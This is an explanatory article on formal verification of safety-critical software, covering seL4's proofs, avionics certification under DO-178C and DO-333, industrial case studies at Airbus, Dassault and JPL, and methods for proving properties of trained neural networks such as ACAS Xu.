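An operating system's *kernel* is the part that has full control of the processor. Mainstream operating systems, often tens of millions of lines of code, run entirely with that control. A *microkernel* keeps only the essential mechanisms, such as memory protection and communication between programs, and runs device drivers and file systems as ordinary programs. The microkernel seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*).

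Its chain of proofs starts from an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does. In 2009, researchers finished proving in the proof assistant Isabelle that the C code does only what the specification allows. Like CompCert's proof, this one matches steps, but in the opposite direction, showing that for each step the C code can take, the specification permits a corresponding one. Further proofs show that the specification enforces integrity (no program changes data without permission) and confidentiality (no program learns data without permission). Since the C code does nothing beyond the specification, it has these properties too.

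The last step is to verify the machine code. seL4's developers use GCC, an unverified compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. They check its output instead of proving the compiler correct. An automatic toolchain tries to prove that the machine code is equivalent to the C code as the Isabelle proof interprets it. This also catches cases where GCC and the proof interpret C differently, which a proof about GCC alone might miss. But the check has to succeed again for each new binary, while CompCert's theorem covers every program that compiler accepts.

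The first proof covered 8,500 lines of C and needed 200,000 lines of proof script, about 24 for each line of C. It took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser, one of seL4's creators, reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel with twice the functions would take about four times the work. This makes a similar proof of a mainstream operating system unrealistic.

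seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows that coverage depends on the processor. The table combines it with later announcements in seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* and gives the best-covered configuration of each type:

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved, completed in 2026 | Not listed |
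| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved in 2021 |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved, without a fast route for common requests | Not listed | Not listed |

*seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) reports the RISC-V machine-code result, which is missing from the Foundation's list of configurations. None of these proofs applies to a kernel running on several processor cores.

### Where seL4's defects appear

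seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the remaining trusted base. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The proofs also assume that the hardware works and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Another assumption concerns devices that write to memory directly, as many network cards do. A faulty driver could make such a device overwrite the kernel, so somebody must verify the driver or use hardware that restricts the device. The confidentiality proof does not cover *timing channels*, through which a program can infer a secret from how long something takes.

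According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, while every class of unverified code has produced defects. The project is reporting on its own work here, but it also publishes details of its failures.

seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a critical defect that had been in every earlier version. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough permissions could ask the kernel to carry out a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped, and the kernel would crash. This affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache operations are correct. Heiser had written four months earlier that verification rules out kernel crashes, which holds only if those assumptions are true. A later release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code that the proofs leave out. The AI company Anthropic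 reported some of the problems it fixed.

### An attack on a helicopter in flight

The American defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One of the aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the work in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018).

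The engineers first put the helicopter's existing mission software, including its Linux operating system, into a virtual machine on top of seL4, rather than rewriting the software and proving all of it. Then they gradually moved the important parts into separate compartments and allowed only the communication that the mission needed. Attackers who took over a camera program could then damage its compartment but not reach the others.

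DARPA's team of professional attackers had access to the camera's compartment but could not break out of it. During a flight from Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

HACMS showed that a small proved kernel can protect a system made mostly of unproved software if engineers divide the system sensibly. The failed attacks are weaker evidence than the proofs, since a better team or more time might have succeeded. Isolation also does not make the flight software correct. If the program that computes the route contains a mistake, seL4 will protect the program, but the program will still send the helicopter to the wrong place.

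### Bounds on time and memory

CompCert's theorem covers a program's inputs and outputs but not its running time. Engineers calculate *worst-case execution time*, an upper bound on the running time, from the machine code and a model of the processor. An analyser divides the code into blocks without branches, bounds the time for each block, and looks for the path with the longest total time.

Suppose a routine spends 40 processor cycles reading a sensor and then runs a loop at most 8 times. Each pass needs 10 cycles for the loop test and either 12 or 30 for the work, depending on the data. The final loop test takes another 10. The bound is 40 + 8 × (10 + 30) + 10 = 370 cycles. If the 30-cycle branch can run only once, the true maximum is 244, and an engineer who proves this can tighten the bound.

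Caches make it harder to find how long each block of code takes to run. Reading a value might take 2 cycles if it's in the cache and 50 if it isn't. Abstract interpretation can help by tracking which values must be in the cache at each point, whatever path the program took. But on some processors a quick read can delay later instructions, so the analyser can't simply assume that every uncertain read is slow.

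A control program also has to wait while the kernel runs, so proving that it meets its deadline requires a bound on how long the kernel can take. Researchers calculated such a bound for seL4 on an older Arm processor, but it became out of date when Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. Heiser's group has since repeated the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors, whose designs anybody can inspect.

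A version of seL4 for mixed-criticality systems also limits how much processor time each program may use. In Heiser's example, a control loop needs 20 milliseconds of processing every 100, while a network driver must respond quickly but may use only 2 microseconds in every 10. Even if the driver uses its full 20% share, the loop finishes in about 25 milliseconds. By July 2026 this version had a functional correctness proof on RISC-V, and work on 64-bit Arm was continuing.

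Verification must also bound the *stack*, the memory that each function call reserves for its local data and releases on return. If the stack grows too large, it can overwrite other data. Suppose a main function reserves 100 bytes and calls either A, which needs 200, or B, which needs 50 and calls C, which needs 300. The worst case is the chain through B and C, which needs 100 + 50 + 300 = 450 bytes. If an interrupt can arrive while C is running and its handler needs 120 more, the bound is 570. The calculation uses machine code, because the compiler determines how much each function reserves.

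A function that calls itself has no such bound unless the number of calls can be limited. *Formal Methods Applied to Safety-Critical Systems*, a set of NASA slides by Goodloe, includes the coding rules JPL uses to avoid these problems. They forbid recursion, require a fixed limit on every loop, and forbid dynamic memory allocation after start-up. Similarly, seL4 has a strict limit on its stack, and a program that asks the kernel to create something must supply the memory from its own share.

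### When the hardware fails

A hardware fault can make a correct program fail. Suppose the water tank's controller stores the level as a binary number, and radiation changes one bit so that 2 (0010) becomes 10 (1010). A range check would accept the new value because it is still between 0 and 10. The controller would not refill the tank for several cycles, and the tank would run dry. Comparing the number with a second stored copy would expose the change.

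Aircraft designers deal with such faults by running several computers, but these must agree on what they have received. A faulty sensor unit might send 5 to one computer and 9 to another. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a system whose computers exchange unsigned messages needs at least 3f + 1 of them to tolerate f that fail in arbitrary ways. Four computers can tolerate one such failure, and seven can tolerate two.

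This work grew out of SIFT, a six-processor computer that NASA received in 1981. Its designers split the safety argument into a calculation of the probability that enough hardware would keep working and a proof that was to show that the system gives correct answers whenever enough hardware works. Suppose each computer fails during a ten-hour flight with a probability of 10⁻⁴, independently of the others. The probability that two or more of four computers fail is then about 6 × 10⁻⁸, or 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which misses SIFT's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The probability that three or more of seven fail is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹² per hour, which meets the target.

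NASA later built SPIDER, a fault-tolerant computer designed to withstand electromagnetic interference. Its proof guarantees recovery from the permanent and temporary faults its designers considered normal, provided the number of parts faulty at once stays within a limit. Goodloe states that recovery from a "massive upset" has no mathematical guarantee. A strong pulse could disturb many parts together, exceeding that limit and violating the assumption that parts fail independently. SPIDER's designers therefore suggested shielding, and restarting the processors once the central communication unit had recovered.

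On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command. It diverted to Tampa, where several people went to hospital. On 28 November, Airbus asked airlines to take immediate precautions on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, saying that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

The European regulator EASA was more cautious about the cause. In its emergency directive, it said a malfunction of one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons was a "possible contributing factor". Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation had been unremarkable that day and suggested a cosmic ray from elsewhere. Both explanations involve radiation changing data in a computer, but neither is an official finding of cause.

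For most of the aircraft, the fix was to return to an earlier version of the software, which suggests that how software handles corrupted data matters even when the corruption starts in hardware. Proofs like those described so far usually assume that a variable keeps its value until the program changes it. To cover radiation, engineers would have to add bit changes to the model, assume a limit on how many can happen at once, and prove that the controls remain safe. SPIDER's designers did something similar for failures of whole components.

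### Bugs around verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for mistakes in verified software directly in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They studied three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers store data and must stay consistent when messages arrive late or in a different order. By reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs:

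| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no bugs in the proved protocols themselves.

One of the 11 bugs was in the code that passes clients' requests to Verdi. The code assumed that each read from a network connection returned a complete request, but the network can deliver a request in pieces. Because of another bug, a server that crashed while saving a snapshot of its data could lose that data. The proofs assumed that requests arrived whole and that saved data survived, but the connecting code didn't guarantee either.

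The two tool bugs were potentially worse because they could make the tools accept a program they had not successfully verified. A developer would then see the same message as after a real proof.

The systems were research prototypes, so their connecting code had probably received less testing than a commercial product's would, and the count can't predict how many bugs a verified flight computer contains. The bugs were in a small part of the trusted base, which made them easier to look for. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test these interfaces, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

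## Dividing the work between proof and testing for certification

An aircraft maker that proves part of its software must still get a regulator to accept how much testing the proof replaces. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration, and in Europe it is EASA. Makers usually seek this approval by following DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued in late 2011 to replace DO-178B, the 1992 version.

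Regulators approve software as part of an aircraft or a piece of equipment. The company first agrees on a plan with the regulator, then produces the evidence promised in the plan. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, explains that the standard sets objectives for each stage without prescribing how to develop the software. The company chooses activities that meet those objectives.

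*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) states that, since DO-178B came out, nobody had attributed a death to software that implemented its requirements wrongly. This good record doesn't cover deaths caused by wrong requirements. The standard also lists evidence without setting out the argument that connects it to safety, so it is hard to tell which objectives contributed to the record. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) warns that aircraft systems were becoming more integrated and interacting more, which would make certification harder.

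### Levels and the chain of requirements

The amount of evidence depends on the worst thing that could happen if the software failed:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
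| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

At Airbus, flight-control, warning and communication software usually falls into levels A to C, and maintenance software into D or E.

The standard divides development into a chain of steps from requirements to code. For a hypothetical cabin-pressure warning, a system requirement might be to warn the crew of a dangerous loss of pressure. A high-level software requirement would then specify the pressure limit and the deadline for the warning. Low-level requirements would define what each function computes from its inputs. Programmers write source code from the low-level requirements, and a compiler turns it into executable code.

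Engineers check each link in both directions. Every requirement must lead to something at the next level down, and everything at that level must have a reason for being there. This check is meant to find gaps like the one on the Mars Polar Lander, where a sentence in the system requirements had no counterpart in the software requirements.

Testers then run the executable code against both levels of software requirements. They use normal inputs, and abnormal ones to see whether the program handles them.

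### Measuring what the tests exercised

*Structural coverage* is a measure of which parts of the code these tests exercised. Suppose the water tank gains a manual refill button and a check that the valve works:

```
if valve_ok and (level_low or button): open_valve
```

Statement coverage needs only one test that opens the valve. Decision coverage needs one test in which the whole condition is true and one in which it is false. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, also requires the tests to show that each of the three conditions can change the result while the other two stay the same. Four tests are enough:

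| Test | valve_ok | level_low | button | Valve opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `valve_ok`, tests 1 and 3 only in `level_low`, and tests 3 and 4 only in `button`. Tests 1 and 2 alone would achieve decision coverage, but they would also pass if the programmer had written `if valve_ok` and forgotten the rest, a mistake that test 3 exposes.

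MC/DC keeps the number of tests manageable but leaves some combinations untested. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024. If the programmer typed `xor` instead of `or`, the code would open the valve only when exactly one of `level_low` and `button` is true. All four tests would pass, and they would achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But the valve would stay shut when the water was low and an operator pressed the refill button. A proof would cover all eight combinations and expose the error.

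Coverage is still useful for finding gaps. If the tests never exercise a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose in this product.

### What DO-333 accepts in place of tests

A proof doesn't execute the program, so there is no structural coverage to measure. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, sets out what a company must do instead. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011), the supplement applies only if formal analysis replaces some testing. A company that runs all the usual tests and adds proofs for its own benefit can ignore it.

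Brown and colleagues, who helped draft the supplement, describe its conditions in a 2010 paper. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the company must justify every assumption and the soundness of its method. Reviewers must check that each formal statement is at least as strict as the English requirement behind it. If the proof is about source code, the company also needs evidence that the compiled code keeps the proved property. Even then, Brown and colleagues wrote, testing would remain mandatory and be the main way to verify executable code.

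Four activities together replace structural coverage, including showing that the company has verified every requirement. Once the proofs are complete, most of the remaining work is justifying their assumptions, such as the range of values a sensor can send.

To replace structural coverage with proof, a company must also show that its set of requirements is complete. The requirements must specify the right output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. For example, a function in an Airbus driver reports on a data transfer. Its contract has separate cases for a transfer still in progress, one that finished with an error, and one that finished without an error. A tool can confirm that these cases cover every combination of the two status bits and do not overlap. But Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods can't find every missing requirement, such as one about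 a third bit, so people have to review the set as well. Under the 2010 draft, a company that couldn't demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage.

The company must also check data flow by comparing the inputs that affect each output in the code with those the requirements allow. If the tank's valve command depended on the date, either a requirement would be missing or the code would be wrong.

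Finally, the company has to look for *extraneous code*, which no requirement calls for. Suppose somebody left an extra line in the tank program:

```
if level <= 1: level = level + 9
if level > 10: level = 0
level = level - 1
```

The level after the first line is always between 2 and 10, so the second line never does anything and the original proof still holds. The data-flow check finds nothing odd, because `level` is supposed to depend on `level`. But if a hardware fault changed the stored level to 12, the extra line would set it to 0. With ordinary testing, a coverage tool would have reported that no test ran `level = 0`.

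DO-333 leaves this search to "review or analysis (other than formal)", because by Turing's result no tool can always decide whether a line can run. A sound analyser may treat unreachable code as reachable. The crude analyser from the first example, which allowed levels up to 19, would report that the extra line might run. A tool could flag every line it can't show to be reachable, but Moy and Ledinot expect this would produce too many false alarms to be useful. The other three activities should catch most code that runs and does something unwanted, so the reviewer can look mainly for code that can't run.

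### Trusting the tools

A company that relies on a tool's answer without checking it must *qualify* the tool by collecting evidence that it works for that use. The rules are in a companion standard, DO-330. They are strictest for tools that can put an error into the aircraft, such as code generators, and lighter for provers and analysers, which can only miss one.

Qualifying a compiler takes so much effort that companies rarely do it. Instead, they normally test the executable code and check any machine code that they can't trace to the source code.

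NASA found that formal tools had rarely gone through qualification, so it paid for trials between 2014 and 2016. Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2. According to NASA, a second team, led by Kestrel Technology, did the same for Java PathFinder and the abstract interpretation engine CodeHawk. No regulator had to accept the results of these exercises.

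The Rockwell Collins team also studied a way to avoid qualifying the model checker. In NASA's 2017 report on this work, the model checker produces a certificate for each proof, and a separate program checks the certificate. Only the certificate checker would then need qualification. It can be far simpler than the model checker, just as CompCert's checker for register assignment can be far simpler than the tool whose output it checks. In principle, engineers could also improve the model checker without having to qualify it again.

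### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began moving formal verification from research projects to its software teams in 2001. On parts of the software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport, it replaced some unit tests, which each check one function by itself, with what it called *unit proof*. DO-178B had no rules for this, so Airbus had to get the authorities to accept it as an alternative method.

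During detailed design, Airbus engineers wrote the low-level requirements for each function as a contract and a list of permitted data flows. After they wrote the C code, a proof tool extracted its actual data flows, and engineers compared these with the design. The tool then tried to prove that the function met its contract, and engineers examined the results. Because the proofs covered source code, Airbus also analysed how the compiler and its settings affected the machine code.

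High-level requirements stayed in English, so Airbus continued to run integration tests against them. These tests also checked timing and interaction with hardware. An independent reviewer read the source code to look for lines that could never run.

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort than unit testing, even with the extra analysis. The main saving came in maintenance, because the tool could repeat the proofs automatically after a change. They give no figures for Airbus. The paper's five authors came from Airbus, Dassault-Aviation, the tool maker AdaCore, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and a company called TrustMySoft. Two of them had helped write the DO-333 guidance. The group knew the work first-hand, but most of them also had a reason to present it favourably.

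In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues, also from Airbus, looked back on the same period less enthusiastically. They wrote that formal techniques had so far only had a limited effect on industrial efficiency. Designers still wrote most low-level requirements as informal pseudo-code, the tools did not work well together, and engineers spent a lot of effort preparing the tools' inputs. Verification had grown to about 70% of development costs.

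They therefore made designers write every contract in a formal language. A compiler built by Airbus could then translate each contract into input for a prover or into a test program that checked the results automatically. Engineers could choose proof or testing for each function. For example, they might prove ordinary C code and test a routine written in assembly language. A configuration file recorded which method covered each function. Tested functions still had to meet the structural coverage rule for their level.

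Airbus was using this process on two medium-sized projects. About 90% of the code was suitable for unit proof, and about 90% of the proofs ran automatically once engineers had supplied the loop invariants. Airbus was also introducing CompCert, whose proof removed the need to trace machine code back to the source, a check that level A usually requires.

Airbus had not met the original goal of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. The team was confident of reaching a 50% productivity gain on the two projects but had no definite measurements yet. It planned to use the process next on the flight warning computer of the company's single-aisle aircraft and on a computer for the regional aircraft maker ATR. It also hoped to save more time by generating outlines of loop invariants and by limiting tests to input values that static analysis shows can occur.

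### Robustness at Dassault

Dassault-Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, began experimenting with formal verification in 2004. Its flight-control engineers draw a graphical model, and a tool generates C code from it in units of about 50,000 lines. The model contains a few hundred assertions, most of which limit the range of a value passed to a library function. The engineers wanted to know whether abnormal inputs could violate an assertion.

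Designing tests for this would have been expensive and inconclusive, so Dassault had never used them. Instead, control engineers had followed design rules that kept the ranges simple, then argued by hand that no input could violate an assertion. This took about one person-month per release.

In the experiment, Frama-C's abstract interpretation component proved about 85% of the assertions and also checked for runtime errors such as overflows. Its deductive verification component proved the rest. An expert needed about one person-month to set up the analysis, mostly because the tool needed a few extra assertions about the results of complicated numerical functions. Finding these required deep knowledge of both the model and the tool.

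Dassault therefore saved nothing on the first release. After that, the engineers who checked the model could repeat the analysis themselves until an algorithm changed substantially, and they saved roughly a person-month per release. The proofs replaced a manual argument, although Moy and Ledinot present the case as an alternative to testing. The case is good evidence that proof takes less work with repetition, but it does not show how much testing a company can drop.

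### NASA's worked examples

Companies that wanted to follow DO-333 had few examples to copy. In 2012 NASA gave Boeing and Rockwell Collins the task of producing some, and the result was Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*. Its three studies all concern a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's motion with what the pilots have selected and generates steering commands. The system has two channels, one for each pilot's side.

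One study uses theorem proving, one model checking and one abstract interpretation, each on a different aspect of the system. Model checking suits the *mode logic*, the rules that determine whether the system should hold an altitude, follow a heading or do something else. These rules have many combinations but little arithmetic. For each method, Cofer and Miller identify the evidence that a company could offer for particular DO-178C objectives. They did not attempt a complete certification, so the studies do not show whether a regulator would have approved that evidence.

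### How JPL checked Curiosity

JPL did not need an aviation regulator's approval for the Curiosity rover, and it combined its methods differently. The rover's software was larger than that of all earlier Mars missions together, and the part that controlled the landing would run once, for a few minutes. JPL tested the software, model checked some critical parts, and relied on several checks that took less effort and covered all of the software.

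The flight code had to follow 31 coding rules. JPL adopted a rule only if it addressed a cause of trouble on earlier missions and a tool could check it. Every night, four static analysers examined the whole program. Their reports overlapped surprisingly little, so each tool found problems the others missed. JPL had chosen the analysers partly for their low rate of false alarms. They were bug finders, so even a clean report from all four would not have counted as formal analysis under DO-333.

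The analysers' reports went into the same system as human reviewers' comments. The programmer responsible for a module had to agree, disagree or ask for a discussion on each item, and one meeting per review settled whatever remained. JPL held 145 of these reviews between 2008 and 2012, covering about 10,000 comments from people and 30,000 reports from tools. About 84% of the items led to a change in the code, and the rate was almost the same for people and tools. Programmers disagreed with about 12% of the items, and the final review overruled them in a third of those cases.

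The high rate of changes shows that the programmers took the reports seriously. Some of the changes only brought code into line with a rule, so the rate doesn't measure how many serious faults the reviews prevented. Nor can it measure how many faults remained.

JPL also put assertions throughout the code, about one for every 44 lines. Earlier missions had switched their assertions off after testing, but Curiosity's stayed on in flight. If one failed, the normal response was to put the spacecraft into a safe state and let engineers investigate. This gives some protection against faults that earlier checks missed. Stopping works when a spacecraft can wait, but Ariane 5 was lost after both its guidance units responded to an error by shutting down. An aircraft's flight controls can't stop either, so proving beforehand that an assertion will never fail is more valuable there.

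For an aircraft program, engineers might divide the work between these methods as follows:

| Property | Evidence that suits it | Tests that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements describe what the aircraft needs | Review, consistency and completeness checks, simulation | Trials with pilots and real equipment, flight tests |
| Tasks cannot deadlock or miss a signal | Model checking of the design or extracted code | Runs under heavy load on the real operating system |
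| Each function meets its contract | Deductive proof | Integration tests against high-level requirements |
| No runtime errors occur | Abstract interpretation, with every alarm resolved | Abnormal inputs on the target computer |
| Outputs depend only on permitted inputs | Data-flow analysis | Integration tests of connected components |
| No code lacks a requirement | Human review, helped by the other analyses | Structural coverage wherever tests replace proof |
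| Compiled code matches the source | A verified compiler or a check of its output | Requirements-based tests of the executable code |
| Deadlines and stack limits hold | Analysis of the machine code | Timing measurements on the finished system |
| Assumptions about sensors and hardware are true | Equipment data and engineering review | Tests of the equipment, including deliberate faults |

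## Proving properties of a trained neural network

People wrote all the programs described so far, and somebody could usually explain what each part was for. A *learned component* is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers have trained such networks to recognise traffic signs, estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision.

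### A program whose behaviour lies in its weights

A simple network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. This is a complete network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

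```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Its weights are all 1 or −1. Larger networks of this kind run the same sort of arithmetic with thousands or millions of weights.

The code that runs a trained neural network has no concurrency and its loops have fixed lengths, so an analyser like Astrée should have little trouble checking it for runtime errors. But nearly everything that matters about the program is in the weights. No requirement determines whether a particular weight should be 0.37 or 0.36, so a reviewer following DO-178C could not trace the weight to one. Structural coverage also helps little, because almost any single input runs every line.

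Deductive verification has a related problem. The loop that found the largest element of an array had an invariant because the variable `m` had a clear meaning at every step. In a trained network, usually nobody can say what `h1` means, so they can't write a contract for it. The verifier has to treat the whole network as one block of arithmetic.

### Robustness and functional properties

The best-known property is *local robustness*, which requires that small changes to one chosen input do not change the network's answer. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write it as

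‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies arg max f(x) = arg max f(c)

Here c is the chosen input, ε is the largest change allowed, and arg max picks the class with the highest score. Suppose a machine raises an alarm when y in the small network reaches 1.5. At the input (0.5, 0), y is 1 and the alarm is off. With ε = 0.1, x1 and x2 can each change by up to 0.1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both stay between 0.3 and 0.7. Then y is at most 1.4, and the alarm stays off for every input in that square.

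A *functional property* covers a whole region of inputs and is based on what the component is for, not on a sample input. For example, the property might be that the output y never exceeds 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

Researchers have compared verification tools on both kinds of property every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems and results. The avionics maker Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part. The robustness properties for these networks allow 2 to 16 sensor values to vary by 5% to 40% around a recorded case. Other properties require the estimate to lie in a stated range whenever the inputs lie in their own stated ranges.

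Functional properties are closer to ordinary requirements. Engineers can write them for inputs such as a temperature or a distance, but when the inputs are the pixels of a photograph, they usually verify local robustness instead.

### Bounding the largest output

To prove that y ≤ 2.5 for the small network, a tool can begin with intervals. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is sound but too loose, because the intervals do not record that both units use the same x2. `h1` reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and `h2` reaches 2 only when x2 is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 for the same input.

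A straight line above the ReLU function keeps this information. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 2)/2, which is the line joining the function's values at the two ends. Applied to both units, this gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, as they should. *Bound propagation* does the same for large networks by carrying linear formulas through the layers until the output has a bound in terms of the inputs. This computation runs well on graphics processors.

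When a unit's input z can be either positive or negative, a tool can use αz as a lower bound on ReLU(z) for any α between 0 and 1. In the small network, setting α = 1 for both units proves only that y ≥ −2, while setting α = 0 for both proves that y ≥ 0, and 0 is the true minimum. The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois, searches for values of α that give tighter bounds.

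The alarm example needed none of this because neither unit switches between on and off over that small square, so the network reduces to the formula y = 2·x1 there. Small changes to an input leave many units fixed on or off, which makes local robustness easier to prove than a property of a large region.

### Splitting into cases

A bound of 3 neither proves nor disproves that y ≤ 2.5. *Branch and bound* splits the problem on whether a chosen unit is on or off, calculates a new bound for each case, and splits again only where it must:

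```
all inputs:        y <= x1 + 2                   at most 3, undecided
h1 off:            y <= (x1 - x2 + 2)/2          at most 2, proved
h1 on:             y <= x1+x2 + (x1-x2+2)/2      at most 3, undecided
    and h2 on:     y  = 2*x1                     at most 2, proved
    and h2 off:    y  = x1 + x2                  at most 2, proved
```

The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches whenever x1 is 1. The tool settled the case with `h1` off without considering whether `h2` was on or off, so it needed three final cases instead of four. In a large network, most of the saving comes from settling cases early like this.

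Once every unit is fixed, the network is linear and a solver can give an exact answer. If the property had been y ≤ 1.9, the case with both units on would have produced a counterexample, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Ignoring rounding, the method therefore always ends with a proof or a counterexample for a ReLU network, given enough time and memory.

A tool can also divide the range of an input. If it cuts the range of x2 into four strips, each 0.5 wide, plain intervals give y ≤ 2.5 in every strip, which completes the proof. Proving y ≤ 2.01 would take 200 strips. Splitting works well for networks with a few inputs, but halving the range of each of an image's 3,072 values would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

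*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes a way to shrink the problem before splitting it. In the small network, the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 already proves the property wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so a tool can discard those inputs. For the remaining inputs, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, so the upper line on each ReLU can be lowered to 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4 and completes the proof without splitting. The α,β-CROWN team says the technique more than halved the size and running time of some hard control problems.

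### Why no known method is fast on every network

A network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. In practice, good bounds let a verifier skip most of them, but deciding exactly whether a property holds is *NP-complete*, so a method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for a large family of notoriously hard problems.

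One of these puzzles asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(r − p − q) gives 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network can add up the outputs of one such unit per clause. Two more units per variable can detect fractions, because ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(p − ½) is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network can add up these values in a second total. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero, so a verifier that can determine whether such an input exists can solve the puzzle.

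The problem is also no harder than the puzzles, because if somebody claims that a counterexample exists and says which units are on, a linear solver can quickly check the claim. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every NP-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

This result concerns the worst case. VNN-COMP 2025 included 100 networks built from such puzzles with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved them all. The result is also much less restrictive than Turing's, because a verifier for ReLU networks can in principle always finish.

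### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that made exact verification possible for networks of practical interest. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's advice had come from a very large table, and researchers had trained 45 small networks to do the same job with far less memory.

Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 weights and constants. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

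Because the inputs have physical meanings, Katz and colleagues could write ten functional properties. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, searched for an input that broke the property. It first treated each unit's input and output as unrelated numbers, then repaired pairs that did not fit the ReLU function. It split a unit into cases only if repairs kept failing.

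VNN-COMP uses the same networks. It checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2025 every problem had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186. One of them, nnenum, used no graphics processor and solved some problems in less than two seconds. Part of the speedup comes from newer computers, but going from days to under two minutes also took better methods.

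The tools proved 139 of the statements about how a network should behave and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter were false. This doesn't mean that the aircraft would collide, since each statement concerns a single advisory, and the outcome also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards.

### What the tools solved in 2025

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, and one withdrew. The organisers ran the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with its own time limit. There were 16 *regular* benchmarks, which at least half of the teams had voted for, and 9 *extended* ones.

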